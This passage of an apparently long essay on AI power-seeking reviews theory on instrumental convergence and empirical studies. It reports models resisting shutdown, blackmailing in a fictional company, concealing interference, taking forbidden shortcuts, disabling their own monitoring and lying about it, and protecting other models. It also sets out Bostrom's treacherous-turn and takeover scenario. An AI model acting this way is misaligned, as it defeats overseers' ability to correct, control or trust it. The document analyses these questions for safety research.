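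His other objection concerns how the outcomes are counted. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. In the grid example, if the operator's one outcome is divided into nine, each with its own independent value, the share of reward functions that favour switching falls from 75 to 25 per cent, even though nothing about the electricity has changed. If agents really would go to Dreamland, developers could easily prevent power-seeking by providing it. But agents might see that its states are all much the same, in which case the number of states was never a good guide to their behaviour.

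This is a serious problem for the percentages, though less of one for the informal argument. The different things a machine could do with its own power supply matter to many goals, while the number of sheep it has counted matters to few. But the theorem doesn't distinguish between the two cases, so somebody has to decide which outcomes to count separately. Thorstad also notes that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity; a machine could resist being switched off and want nothing else from anyone.

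### Random desires

Gallow follows Bostrom's advice not to assume that a superintelligence will want what people want, and draws the desires of an imaginary superintelligence, Sia, at random. Every possible history of the world gets a number for how well it satisfies Sia's desires. The numbers are drawn independently, from distributions that are symmetric around the same average. In a single choice between two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either one, even if one is fetching milk and the other is seizing a power station.

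Three biases appear when Sia has more than two acts to choose from or further choices to come. If the numbers follow a normal distribution, Sia leans towards acts that leave less to chance. The score for an uncertain act is an average over many histories, so it tends to fall in the middle. An act with a predictable result is more likely to score very high or very low.

Sia also leans towards keeping its present desires. Suppose it can either keep them and choose between a and b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. Keeping them lets it pick the better of two histories, while changing them leaves only one. If the values of all three histories are drawn from the same distribution, keeping its desires is the better option two times in three.

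The remaining bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. If Sia is offered a different prize each day and the game ends when it takes one, it will probably wait on the first day, because the best prize is probably still to come.

That confirms one item on Bostrom's list, the preservation of goals. Gallow finds no general bias towards self-preservation, cognitive enhancement, better technology or acquiring resources. Enhancement may even leave more to chance, since Sia can't foresee what it will choose once it is cleverer. A preference for having more choices later also doesn't amount to a preference for survival. Gallow imagines Sia choosing between a safe option that leaves it no further choices and a round of Russian roulette that lets it choose again if it survives. If Sia commits to a whole plan at the start, it is much more likely to play roulette.

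A reader of Gallow's online draft replied that his models leave out actions, such as improving technology or gathering resources, that make later actions more effective. The reader proposed a world described by 1,000 numbers over a million time steps. Ordinary actions change one number by 0.01, but an agent that first improves its technology can change it by 0.1. Any single plan that starts with the improvement may be no more likely to beat a given rival plan than to lose to it, but almost all of the best plans could still start that way. Similarly, any two lottery tickets are equally likely to win, but if one city buys more tickets than another, the winner is more likely to come from that city.

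Gallow answered that plans for gaining power might be more numerous but also less predictable, and that he didn't know which effect would be stronger. The reader then suggested removing both effects by making the world fully predictable and giving every first step the same number of continuations.

Whether technology still helps in that world depends on Gallow's assumption that the histories have independent values. If they do, every first step gives Sia the same number of draws, so improving technology has no advantage. But if similar histories have similar values, small changes lead only to histories worth about as much as the present one, while larger changes can reach some that are much better. Most goals anyone can think of give similar histories similar values. For example, a machine whose goal is to have paperclips values a million and one of them about as much as a million. For such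 goals the reader is right. Gallow's result is compatible with a general tendency to seek resources, but it shows that the tendency comes from the structure of goals and can't be derived without knowing anything about them.

### When one kind of power is worth more than another

Tarsney makes fewer assumptions about goals. He measures an agent's power by the range of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome. If one situation offers every lottery that another does and some extra ones, an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose the first. If the extra lotteries widen the range in every direction, any expected-utility maximiser that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will choose the first situation, and will run at least a small risk to get it. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power come close to widening the range in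 this way, because they help with whatever an agent attempts, though he admits that this is an idealisation.

Most real choices involve giving something up, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can then rank every pair of situations in a way that predicts what an agent with unknown goals will probably choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and an agent can either rule one out and leave the other nine equally likely, or make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. Which option gives the agent more useful power depends on what it wants. If nine outcomes are fine and one is terrible, ruling out the terrible one guarantees success, while making a fine one more likely succeeds 11 times in 12. If only one outcome is good, ruling out a different one gives a 1 in 9 chance of getting it, while making the good one more likely gives a 1 in 4 chance.

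The choice between a small private reactor and a large supply that a utility can cut off has the same structure. A machine that is content with most futures but wants to avoid a few terrible ones might choose the reactor, while one with a single huge computation to finish might choose the utility's supply.

Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, involves no such trade-off. No machine could do better than having it, whatever its goals, so Tarsney finds convergence more informative about agents close to absolute power. He leaves open how likely a machine would be to gamble on absolute power when it might fail. In a simple model, success is worth 1 and failure 0, so a machine would try if its probability of success exceeded the value of its present prospects. A machine with prospects worth 0.3 would need a chance above 30 per cent, and one with prospects worth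 0.95 would need a chance above 95 per cent. If present prospects were spread uniformly between 0 and 1, about a tenth of machines would try at a one-in-ten chance.

Two equally capable machines could behave very differently because one is already achieving most of its goals. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence might predict relatively little in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't hope for anything like absolute power and pursuing power is usually very risky.

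He also notes that one agent's power doesn't always come at another's expense. If several friends are ordering a pizza and all of them would accept any topping one of them suggested, each has absolute power over the order. When agents want different things and won't defer, they at least partly compete for power. A machine that builds its own solar farm may take no electricity from anyone, but its operator loses the ability to switch it off.

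### Deriving the incentive without random goals

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, tries to avoid distributions over goals altogether. He starts with any goal that a machine needs time to achieve and that people could interrupt, by shutting the machine down or changing its goal. Let X be how much of the goal it would expect to achieve if nobody intervened, v the probability that somebody does, and L the average loss when they do. The machine then expects to achieve

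X − vL

If X is 100, v is 10 per cent and L is 50, the result is 95. Reducing v to 2 per cent raises it to 99. The calculation is the same whether the goal is to make paperclips or to compute digits of pi, so it doesn't require knowing what most goals are like.

Clark's claim requires the machine to have what he calls a settled goal, meaning that it sees no benefit in letting people correct its goal or its mistakes. If it expected overseers to save it 8 units of value by preventing errors and lose it 5 through unwanted interference, it would do better with them. Clark acknowledges that his claim is nearly true by definition once he has stated its conditions, and that nobody has established how many AI systems would meet them.

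He also holds constant everything that people supply to the machine, including its electricity. His result is therefore about making people less willing to use the off switch. It gives a machine a more direct reason to persuade its operators than to build a power station, since by building one it might lose much of what they provide.

Clark's more surprising argument is that a benevolent machine might have a reason to manipulate the people who can switch it off. A machine whose goal really is human welfare has no reason to exterminate people, since that would destroy what it values. But there may be only a few hundred people who can switch it off, and if the machine adds up the welfare of eight billion people, harming those few hundred barely changes the total. Clark gives two kinds of exception. The goal might forbid manipulation outright instead of weighing it as a harm, or being governed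 without real control might harm everyone and not only the overseers. In the grid example, then, a machine could care a great deal about people and still have a w close to zero.

Clark thinks this answers part of Gallow's criticism, because the direction of the incentive no longer depends on how anyone samples the goals. He concedes that the incentive does not predict behaviour unless its size is known. The size could be very small. If people have little reason to intervene, v is already near zero, so a machine would gain almost nothing by reducing it further, and its easiest option is to do as it is told.

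### How badly training would have to fail

None of these models specifies what goals a machine learns in training. People who expect trouble often point to systems that learned something their designers didn't intend. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for having few visibly dry tomato plants and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

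Thorstad accepts that such failures will continue but doubts that they will be bad enough to cause a catastrophe. A machine that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but no cause for worry. To be catastrophic, a machine must care far too little about disempowering people, or value something else enough to outweigh that concern. Thorstad argues that the familiar examples rely heavily on very simple systems, while language models understand what people mean. He told GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

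The best reply is that the model understood what people want, but understanding this is different from wanting it, as Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies. A machine with dangerous goals could therefore give the same answer. Thorstad himself observes that a system that aimed to disempower humanity would be unlikely to announce its plans. His conversation is good evidence against the worry that a machine would misread its instructions, but much weaker evidence about what a machine would do if it had a real chance to escape control.

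A small failure might also be enough. Training could teach a machine to be honest, care about patients and obey the law in ordinary work without settling how much it values people's ability to switch it off, because no training task gave it a serious opportunity to remove that ability. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár made a formal argument of this kind in 2023. According to Clark, they start from all the goals compatible with an agent's training and argue that an agent with one of those goals is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

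Thorstad could answer that many goals may be compatible with training but not equally likely to result from it. Most people would expect a well-brought-up person not to try to seize a country, even though that person has probably never had the chance. Training on a vast amount of human writing might have a similar effect on a machine. This is a reasonable hope, but neither side can settle it by argument, because it depends on what training does to systems unlike any people have built before.

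The two sides also disagree about the burden of proof. Thorstad wants a strong argument before governments act on a strong claim, and he is right that nobody has shown that most capable machines would try to disempower humanity. Tarsney replies in effect that nobody needs to show this, because the risk may already be too high if developers can't be very confident before deployment that they have removed a tendency to seek power. He writes that a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligence had such a tendency "would be more than enough to worry about", though he doesn't claim the chance is that high and isn't sure alignment will be hard.

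### Direction, strength and likelihood

Theory is clearest about which way a machine would lean. If a machine with a lasting goal could get a secure power supply without effort, risk or the loss of anything it valued, it would usually have a reason to want one. Exceptions are easy to invent, such as a machine whose goal is to be switched off, but hardly anyone would want to build one for ordinary work.

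Theory provides formulas for the strength of the incentive, but not the numbers to put into them. Nobody has measured w for a real system, and in the grid example raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the share of machines that switch from 65 to 27 per cent. That strength also changes with a machine's circumstances. A system that would certainly fail to take over today might find the same attempt worthwhile in five years, even if its goals stayed the same.

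How likely an AI is to prefer its own power supply depends on how often training produces machines that give little weight to people's control, and no theorem can give that figure. Suppose, for illustration, that one newly trained model in a hundred gives that control no weight and otherwise behaves like the system in the grid example, losing nothing by switching, while the other 99 would never switch. The chance that a new model would prefer an independent supply is then 0.75 per cent. If a company runs a million copies of that model and one of them would prefer to leave the grid, nearly all of them probably would, because they all have the same training. The company should therefore not expect about 7,500 of the copies to want an independent supply.

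## Judging the evidence from existing AI systems

The theorems do not settle how much weight a trained AI system gives to people's control over it. Since 2025, several teams have tried to find out by giving existing systems a chance to avoid shutdown or take resources without permission. Most of these systems are agents built on language models. An agent works through a task in many steps and can run programs, edit files and send messages.

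The results bear on the third premise, that a superintelligence would pursue energy, matter and security far enough to take control from people. Tests of existing systems can show whether this tendency appears in a mild form and what makes it stronger or weaker, but they cannot directly show that the premise is true.

### What would count as evidence

Suppose an agent is running a climate simulation on computers rented until Thursday, and it extends the rental without asking. If its instructions were to keep the simulation going whatever happened, it was only obeying them, and the instructions need to be improved. If the simulation had already finished, the agent had no use for the extra computers and probably made a mistake. The extension starts to look like instrumental behaviour if nobody asked for it and it helped the agent finish. The evidence is much stronger if the instructions also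 said clearly that the rental must end on Thursday, because the agent then put the usefulness of the computers above what people had told it.

Role-play could still explain the result. Language models are trained on a lot of fiction about computers that turn on their makers, so a model in a dramatic situation may continue the story. It may also detect that it is being tested and treat the shutdown as a puzzle. Researchers can check for this by making the situation less dramatic while keeping the incentive the same.

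Over-persistence is harder to separate from what Bostrom predicted. An over-persistent agent works around every obstacle to its task, whether a broken link or a safety rule, because doing so helps with the task. That makes the behaviour instrumental in a narrow sense. Once the simulation finished on Friday, an agent that was only persistent would let the rental lapse. Bostrom's argument is about an agent with a goal that goes beyond the simulation, which would have a reason to keep the computers.

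### Resisting shutdown

In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that looks for dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88 to 95 per cent of the time.

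Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When the instruction added that Grok 4 should comply even if this interrupted its task, it still resisted 67 per cent of the time. Its rate fell to 2 per cent only when the instruction put shutdown above everything else.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reanalysed the experiment using a stricter measure that counted any hesitation as a failure. By this measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 7 per cent of runs at first, and in 84 per cent when the researchers warned it to allow a shutdown. It complied in all 1,000 runs when they made clear that the shutdown mattered more than the maths, and again in all 1,000 when they also told it that a newer model would replace it and that it would be gone for good. The same instructions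 worked on o3 and o4-mini. All three models also complied every time if the shutdown came after they had handed in their answers, which is the Friday test in the example above.

The models had two conflicting instructions, and most stopped resisting once they were told which one took priority. A survival drive would not disappear so easily. In 89 per cent of the failures that remained after the warning, Gemini's written reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown was part of the puzzle.

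A reader replied to Google DeepMind that ambiguity was the wrong explanation. The reader thought the models had worked out that avoiding shutdown was useful but had given explicit instructions more weight. One of the researchers replied by distinguishing narrow instrumental convergence, in which a model avoids shutdown because it would interrupt its current task, from a general tendency toward self-preservation that training might produce. He thought the narrow kind explained everything the researchers had seen. The reader did not see why anything more was needed, since a goal is convergent when the same reasoning applies to so many tasks.

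The researcher is right that the experiment gives no sign of a general drive, but Bostrom's argument doesn't require one. A machine with a large enough task could cause a great deal of trouble with only a narrow drive. People are protected in these experiments because most models gave clear instructions more weight than finishing the maths. Grok 4 often did not, even when the instruction covered exactly the conflict it faced.

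### Blackmail in a fictional company

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published a more alarming result in June 2025 in a study called *Agentic Misalignment*. Claude Opus 4 read in a fictional company's emails that it was about to be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of runs (Fortune, 2025). The researchers had designed the situation so that a model's only real options were to accept its replacement or attempt blackmail.

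Because the test forced a choice, the 96 per cent figure is useless for estimating how often a model would blackmail someone in ordinary work, where it could argue, complain or do little. But the forced choice does not account for the blackmail, because the model could have accepted replacement.

Role-play is a more serious rival explanation. An affair, an incriminating email and a deadline are common elements of thrillers, and a model trained on thousands of thrillers can predict how such a story continues. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research of this kind with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace later reviewed hours of video of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without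 realising it.

Summerfield and his co-authors, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, think that research on scheming AI has made similar mistakes. They object that it relies on striking anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes models in terms of beliefs and desires without justification. In some experiments, researchers told a model to achieve its goal at all costs and then reported that it had broken rules to do so. This shows that the model can break rules, but not that it tends to do so without prompting. Summerfield and his co-authors want better experiments because they take the danger seriously.

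The engineer would take little comfort in learning that the agent was role-playing a story, because it would still have sent the threatening email. But the agent's reason matters for Bostrom's argument, since he predicts that a machine will seek security because security is useful. A model that was copying villains might do harm even when it had nothing to gain, and might behave well in an undramatic situation where it had a lot to gain.

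Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) write in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. For this follow-up, they searched for new failures in simulated workplaces. In one scenario, managers at an AI laboratory had overruled an agent's objection to an experiment on AI models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11 of them. Eleven other models concealed interference in only 1 of their 220 combined runs, though each sometimes interfered openly.

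The researchers had adjusted the scenario while trying it on a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they warn against ranking models by these figures. Gemini also remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. Even if its behaviour was sincere, it is not a good example of instrumental convergence, because the backstory gave the agent a moral objection to the experiment, and the agent acted on it without gaining resources or protecting itself from shutdown. People could lose control of a machine because of objections like this even if Bostrom were wrong about resources.

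### Ordinary work with proper controls

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) answers several of the UK institute's criticisms. The study gave ten models seven routine computing jobs, such as keeping a cloud service running on a tight budget or finishing an analysis before a rented machine shut down. Each job had an approved procedure and a shortcut that the prompt never mentioned, for example taking credits from another team's budget without approval. A program checked the state of the computer, so the main results did not depend on anyone's interpretation of what the model wrote.

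The researchers ran every job three times with each model under eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. After correcting two cases by hand, they counted shortcuts in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. The counts below follow from that total and the differences the researchers report between conditions.

| Condition | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, approved procedure works | 4 |
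| The same, with the agent under observation | 6 |
| The same, with critical stakes | 4 |
| The same, with critical stakes in existential terms | 3 |
| Rules vague | 14 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, approved procedure blocked | 37 |

The two conditions in which the agents were allowed to take the shortcut are the most informative for Bostrom's argument. The agents took it 17 times when it helped with the job and only once when it did not. Neither imitation of fiction nor a habit of pressing every available button would produce that difference. The agents seem to have taken the shortcut because it was useful, as Bostrom's theory predicts.

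However, the overall figure of 5.1 per cent includes both permitted and forbidden shortcuts. When the rules clearly forbade the shortcut and the approved procedure worked, the agents took the shortcut in 17 of 840 runs, or 2 per cent. When the approved procedure was blocked, they took it in nearly 18 per cent of runs. Most of the agents that took shortcuts had tried the approved procedure first, and most had opened a document that set out the relevant limits. So a small number of runs meet the standard set by the rental example, because nobody asked for the shortcut, it served the task, and the agent took it against a clear rule.

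Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models on the three worst jobs, 13 of 18 runs with a blocked procedure ended in a shortcut. Either reminding the models of the policy or giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck reduced this to 4 of 18. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no coherent planning against the people the agents worked for. An agent can break a rule by borrowing another team's credits to finish a job without trying to become independent of the finance department.

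Another study tested whether models would try to preserve themselves or acquire resources in four realistic settings. Elstner, a co-author, puts the usual rate of scheming near zero, apart from 3 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro in one setting. Prompts written to encourage independence and single-mindedness could raise the rate much higher, but wording from real products rarely did. A Google DeepMind team told Fortune (2026) that businesses almost never use the goal-emphasising language common in safety tests.

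That does not explain why, in experiments at Berkeley and Santa Cruz described in the same article, models protected other models from shutdown even though their prompts did not stress the importance of any goal. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a model it had worked well with before. It is hard to see what Gemini gained by this, so loyalty copied from human writing is at least as good an explanation as instrumental convergence.

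### Does training make it worse?

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results, which may encourage instrumental behaviour. Yufei He and colleagues examined this in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025) with InstrumentalEval, a test that others can now use. Its 76 tasks cover themes such as evading shutdown, self-copying and hiding unwanted behaviour. A second language model judges whether the answers contain instrumental reasoning.

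In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) ran the test on successive versions of one small model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at different points in its training. The rate was 25 per cent after training on example answers and 38 per cent after training on preferences between answers. It then rose to 46 per cent early in reinforcement learning and fell to 12 per cent by the end. Compared with the version trained only on examples, the final model had stopped showing the behaviour on 13 tasks and started showing it on 3.

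The fall is clearer than the rise, because a second judge agreed with the first on 88 per cent of the final answers but only 55 per cent of those at the peak, which is not much better than chance. The test also measures what a model writes, not what it does when it has access to something valuable. And this model's reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program could check, as in maths and coding. Extra computers or money would not have helped with those, so training was unlikely to teach the model to seek them. Training on month-long projects with budgets could produce different results.

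### OpenAI's incidents

Outside staged experiments, the fullest public record of AI agents acting without authorisation comes from OpenAI. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company had published 19 cases by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June. One agent collected data from a government website without permission. Another spent cryptocurrency from a wallet that its testers had not given it. In both cases, the agent questioned in its written reasoning whether the action was acceptable, then went ahead. OpenAI often found out about the incidents months later.

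Later that month OpenAI described two agents that had weakened monitoring of their own behaviour during coding jobs. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both had treated routine instructions as permission, and one then falsely denied what it had done. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no "satisfying explanation" yet. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), it has not determined whether the cause was overzealous obedience or a tendency to evade monitoring.

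OpenAI had already described the general problem in July. According to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), persistence lets long-running models solve difficult problems but also gives them more opportunities for unwanted actions. The company paused internal access to one such model while it built new safeguards. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, blames training. If an automated grader fails to detect cheating, it rewards the cheating, which makes the model more likely to cheat again.

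Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, judges this sort of behaviour more harshly and calls it an early form of instrumental convergence. The disagreement is partly about words, because an agent that exceeds its permissions to finish a job is both over-persistent and using a convergent means. But the two descriptions lead to different expectations about what happens after the job is done. OpenAI's cases mostly concern access, data or money that an agent could use for its current task, and the published accounts show no agent building up a reserve for later.

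Over-persistence explains the false denial less well, since the job was already finished. The agent may have lied, or it may have given a wrong account of its own work, as language models often do. These incidents also have no control conditions, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many uneventful runs there were besides the 19 cases. The incidents show that agents sometimes overstep real limits, but they can't show how often or why.

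### The Riemann hypothesis

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used a version of Minsky's example about the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. In his version, a machine whose final goal is to settle the conjecture turns the solar system, including the bodies of the people who wanted the answer, into computing hardware.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). An outside mathematician's computer checks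 also confirmed it, according to Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Claude did not take control of anyone's computers or electricity while working on the proof.

This counts against the careless reading of Bostrom that any machine able to prove the Riemann hypothesis would take whatever resources it could. It also shows that solving the problem did not take a planet's worth of hardware. If Bostrom's example is read as a forecast about the first machine to solve the problem, the forecast was wrong.

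Bostrom's example, though, is a machine that cares only about the conjecture. Claude was working with a mathematician who guided the approach until near the end, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), and its training covered many things besides number theory. Whether or not someone thinks Bostrom's machine would take over the solar system, they should have expected Claude to behave as it did, so the outcome gives them no reason to change their mind about that machine.

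A proof might not have stopped Bostrom's machine either. Like the machine that wants only 32 paperclips, it could always check again, because the checking software or the computer running it might have a fault.

The episode bears on Bostrom's view that a machine with one simple goal would be easier to make than one with human-like values. The system that helped find the proof is a general assistant, not a machine built around a single goal. This makes Bostrom's machine seem less like the default product of AI research, but it doesn't rule out a later system acquiring such a goal.

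### From current models to a superintelligence

Thorstad gives four reasons why the shutdown experiments are weak evidence about catastrophe. The models were not in a position to cause serious harm, the results come from one study of one task, most of the persistent resistance came from Grok 4, and clearer instructions removed it in the models that Google DeepMind tested. The second reason has weakened, since *Instrumental Choices* found that models took forbidden shortcuts in several kinds of work. The first still applies to all of this research, because researchers have not given a model a real chance to disempower humanity, and should not do so.

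A current agent would almost certainly fail to escape human control for good, so it has little reason to try, whatever its goals. Its good behaviour could come from its values or from its weakness, and we can't find out which by running more experiments of the same kind, because the two would look the same in a test.

Test awareness causes a similar problem. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs that a model suspected a test in only 11 of their 1,680 transcripts, but they can't tell how often a model suspected one without writing it down. A superintelligence would presumably be much better at telling a test from real use. Good test results may therefore become less reassuring as systems improve, unless researchers can examine a model's goals without relying on its behaviour.

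Small failure rates also matter more when a system has many opportunities to fail. If the true rate of resistance in Google DeepMind's experiment were 0.3 per cent, the researchers would still have had about a one-in-twenty chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 runs. A system with that rate would have about a 78 per cent chance of failing at least once in 500 independent opportunities. One failure would probably be minor in a current model, but it might be enough for a superintelligence to take control.

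However, the evidence does not show that misbehaviour rises steadily with capability. The most capable models in Palisade's experiment resisted the most, but Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were among the strongest models in the 2026 study and never took a shortcut. Developers can evidently reduce particular kinds of misbehaviour while making models more capable. The third premise depends on whether they have changed what the models value, or only how the models act in situations that resemble the tests.

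A more informative experiment would repeat the comparison between useful and useless shortcuts on successive generations of models, using longer tasks and resources that stayed valuable after the task. If newer models increasingly took and kept such resources against clear instructions, the third premise would look much stronger. If they gave the resources up after the task, even when they could easily keep them, that would be better evidence against the premise than more tests on maths problems.

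## Judging whether a superintelligence could take over its power supply

A superintelligence might want its own power supply but be unable to get one, so the fourth premise is that it could take control from people if it tried. Bostrom defends this premise in chapter 6 of *Superintelligence*, where he assumes that a machine wants to rule the world and asks whether it would succeed.

### Six superpowers

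Bostrom doubts that people could judge from a test score what a superintelligence could do. He writes that if a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, nobody would know what that meant in practice. He instead lists six tasks that would matter in a struggle for control, and says a system that is good enough at one of them has a "superpower".

| Superpower | What it would let a machine do |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Make itself more intelligent |
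| Strategising | Reach distant goals and overcome intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Win human support and persuade organisations and states |
| Hacking | Take computing power, money or infrastructure |
| Technology research | Develop weapons, surveillance and spacecraft |
| Economic productivity | Earn money to buy influence, services and hardware |

Whether a machine has a superpower depends on how its abilities compare with those of others. It has the hacking superpower only if it is far better than the security experts it faces. To have the superpower of technology research, economic productivity or intelligence amplification, it must be substantially better at that task than the rest of civilisation combined, so only one agent can have each of these three at a time.

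This makes the premise almost true by definition for a machine that has all six. If it could do more research than every laboratory on Earth combined, it could surely secure its own electricity. It is doubtful whether any machine would get that far ahead, especially since the rest of civilisation includes everyone else's AI systems. Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world.

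### From software to a singleton

Bostrom's takeover scenario has four phases. In the pre-criticality phase, researchers build a "seed AI", which can improve its own intelligence but at first needs programmers to do most of the work. The recursive self-improvement phase begins when the AI becomes better at designing AI than the programmers. Each improvement makes it better at finding the next, and it gains all six of what Bostrom calls "superpowers". In the covert preparation phase, it plans for the long term, hides its abilities and finds ways to act in the physical world, perhaps through robots, money or human helpers. In the overt implementation phase, it no longer needs secrecy and may begin by eliminating humanity and any automatic systems that could oppose it.

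Bostrom asks readers not to fixate on the details of any one scenario. He argues that a scenario people can think of sets only a lower bound on how quickly and efficiently a superintelligence could reach its goals, because the superintelligence would probably find a better plan. But a scenario sets that bound only if it would work, which rules out any that depends on a technology nobody can build.

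In the book excerpt *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, Bostrom calls an AI's switch from cooperation to attack the "treacherous turn". He imagines years in which smarter driverless vehicles crash less often and smarter military drones kill fewer bystanders, so people conclude that more intelligence makes AI safer. That holds until an AI with different goals becomes strong enough to defeat them, and then it stops cooperating without warning. Before then, it might pay its electricity bills on time for years, or even let its developers switch it off if it expected them to build a successor with much the same goal.

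The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, accepts that nobody can rule out such a takeover but sees no reason to think it especially likely. He suggests looking for treacherous turns in less capable systems. Good behaviour in a weak system would not show whether he or Bostrom is right, because both would expect it. However, a machine that was going to deceive people would probably be bad at it at first, so developers should catch some clumsy attempts before a successful one, though they might not if its ability to deceive improved from poor to excellent within a few days.

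### Solar panels and reactors

Electricity comes into Bostrom's scenario only in the last phase, as part of an alternative to a direct attack. He writes that if the AI is sure people can't interfere, it may not target them, but they may die because it destroys their habitat by covering the Earth's surface with solar panels, nuclear reactors, supercomputing facilities, rocket launchers or other installations. He thinks the AI could do this in days or weeks, using factories that build with molecular precision. Reason's review of the book, *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, describes the passage the same way.

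In Bostrom's book, a superintelligence first reaches a position where people cannot stop it, and then builds its own power stations. The popular summary reverses this order, suggesting that the machine becomes independent of people by gaining control of its power supply. Until those stations are running, it depends on electricity that people generate, and Bostrom does not explain how it would keep that supply during a conflict. If it killed everyone before its own stations were ready, it would have to run the existing grid without the people who maintain it.

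A machine could gain control of electricity by seizing existing power stations, building new ones, or being put in charge of them by their owners. Bostrom's scenario relies on building new ones. He says a machine with the hacking superpower could hijack infrastructure, but no later step in the scenario requires this. Seizing a grid through software would be risky, because it would reveal the machine's intentions while engineers could still disconnect equipment by hand.

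A superintelligence could be given control of a power supply without using superpowers or deception. A utility might let an AI system balance supply and demand because it did this more cheaply than people, then let it schedule repairs, and eventually close the control room. The owners could take the work back as long as they still employed people who knew how to do it. After that, they would still own the grid but might be unable to run it without the machine. This would put the machine in a strong position if it stopped following its owners' instructions, though it would not give the machine power over people if it always followed them.

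### Why not pull the plug?

When an interviewer for Oxford University Press (2014) asked Bostrom about pulling the plug or removing the batteries, he gave two replies that he has used many times since. He first said that some systems are hard to switch off even though they have no plans of their own, and asked where the off switch for the internet was. He also said that a superintelligence would expect people to try to switch it off and would take precautions. He suggested that its plans would very likely work, unlike those of film villains, which human writers devise to make a good plot.

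In the Oxford Martin School's version of the interview, Bostrom then asks why the other great apes don't simply attack humans who encroach on their territory. In his 2015 TED talk, he asked why chimpanzees and Neanderthals had not "flicked the off switch to humanity", since they "certainly had reasons", according to IBTimes UK's *AI expert Nick Bostrom*. Relative to body weight, a chimpanzee is about twice as strong as a fit man, he notes in Amara's transcript of the talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, yet the fate of chimpanzees depends largely on people.

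The comparison with the internet shows that a system can be too widespread and too useful for anyone to turn off. But the internet runs on a vast number of separately owned machines, while a large AI model may run in a few data centres whose owners could cut the cables. They might hesitate if a hospital relied on the model and could suffer badly, but they could still do it. Bostrom's reply becomes stronger as more services come to depend on AI.

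The comparison with apes leaves out that people design AI systems, test them and supply all their electricity, while chimpanzees did nothing similar for humans. Bostrom acknowledges this advantage. In an interview published by WVPE (2015), he agreed that pulling the plug is certainly possible today and said that "we get to make the first move". But he argues that the advantage runs out if people wait too long. People can disconnect a machine they distrust while it depends on them for electricity, so a superintelligence would try to avoid arousing distrust until it no longer depended on them.

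### Does more intelligence bring more power?

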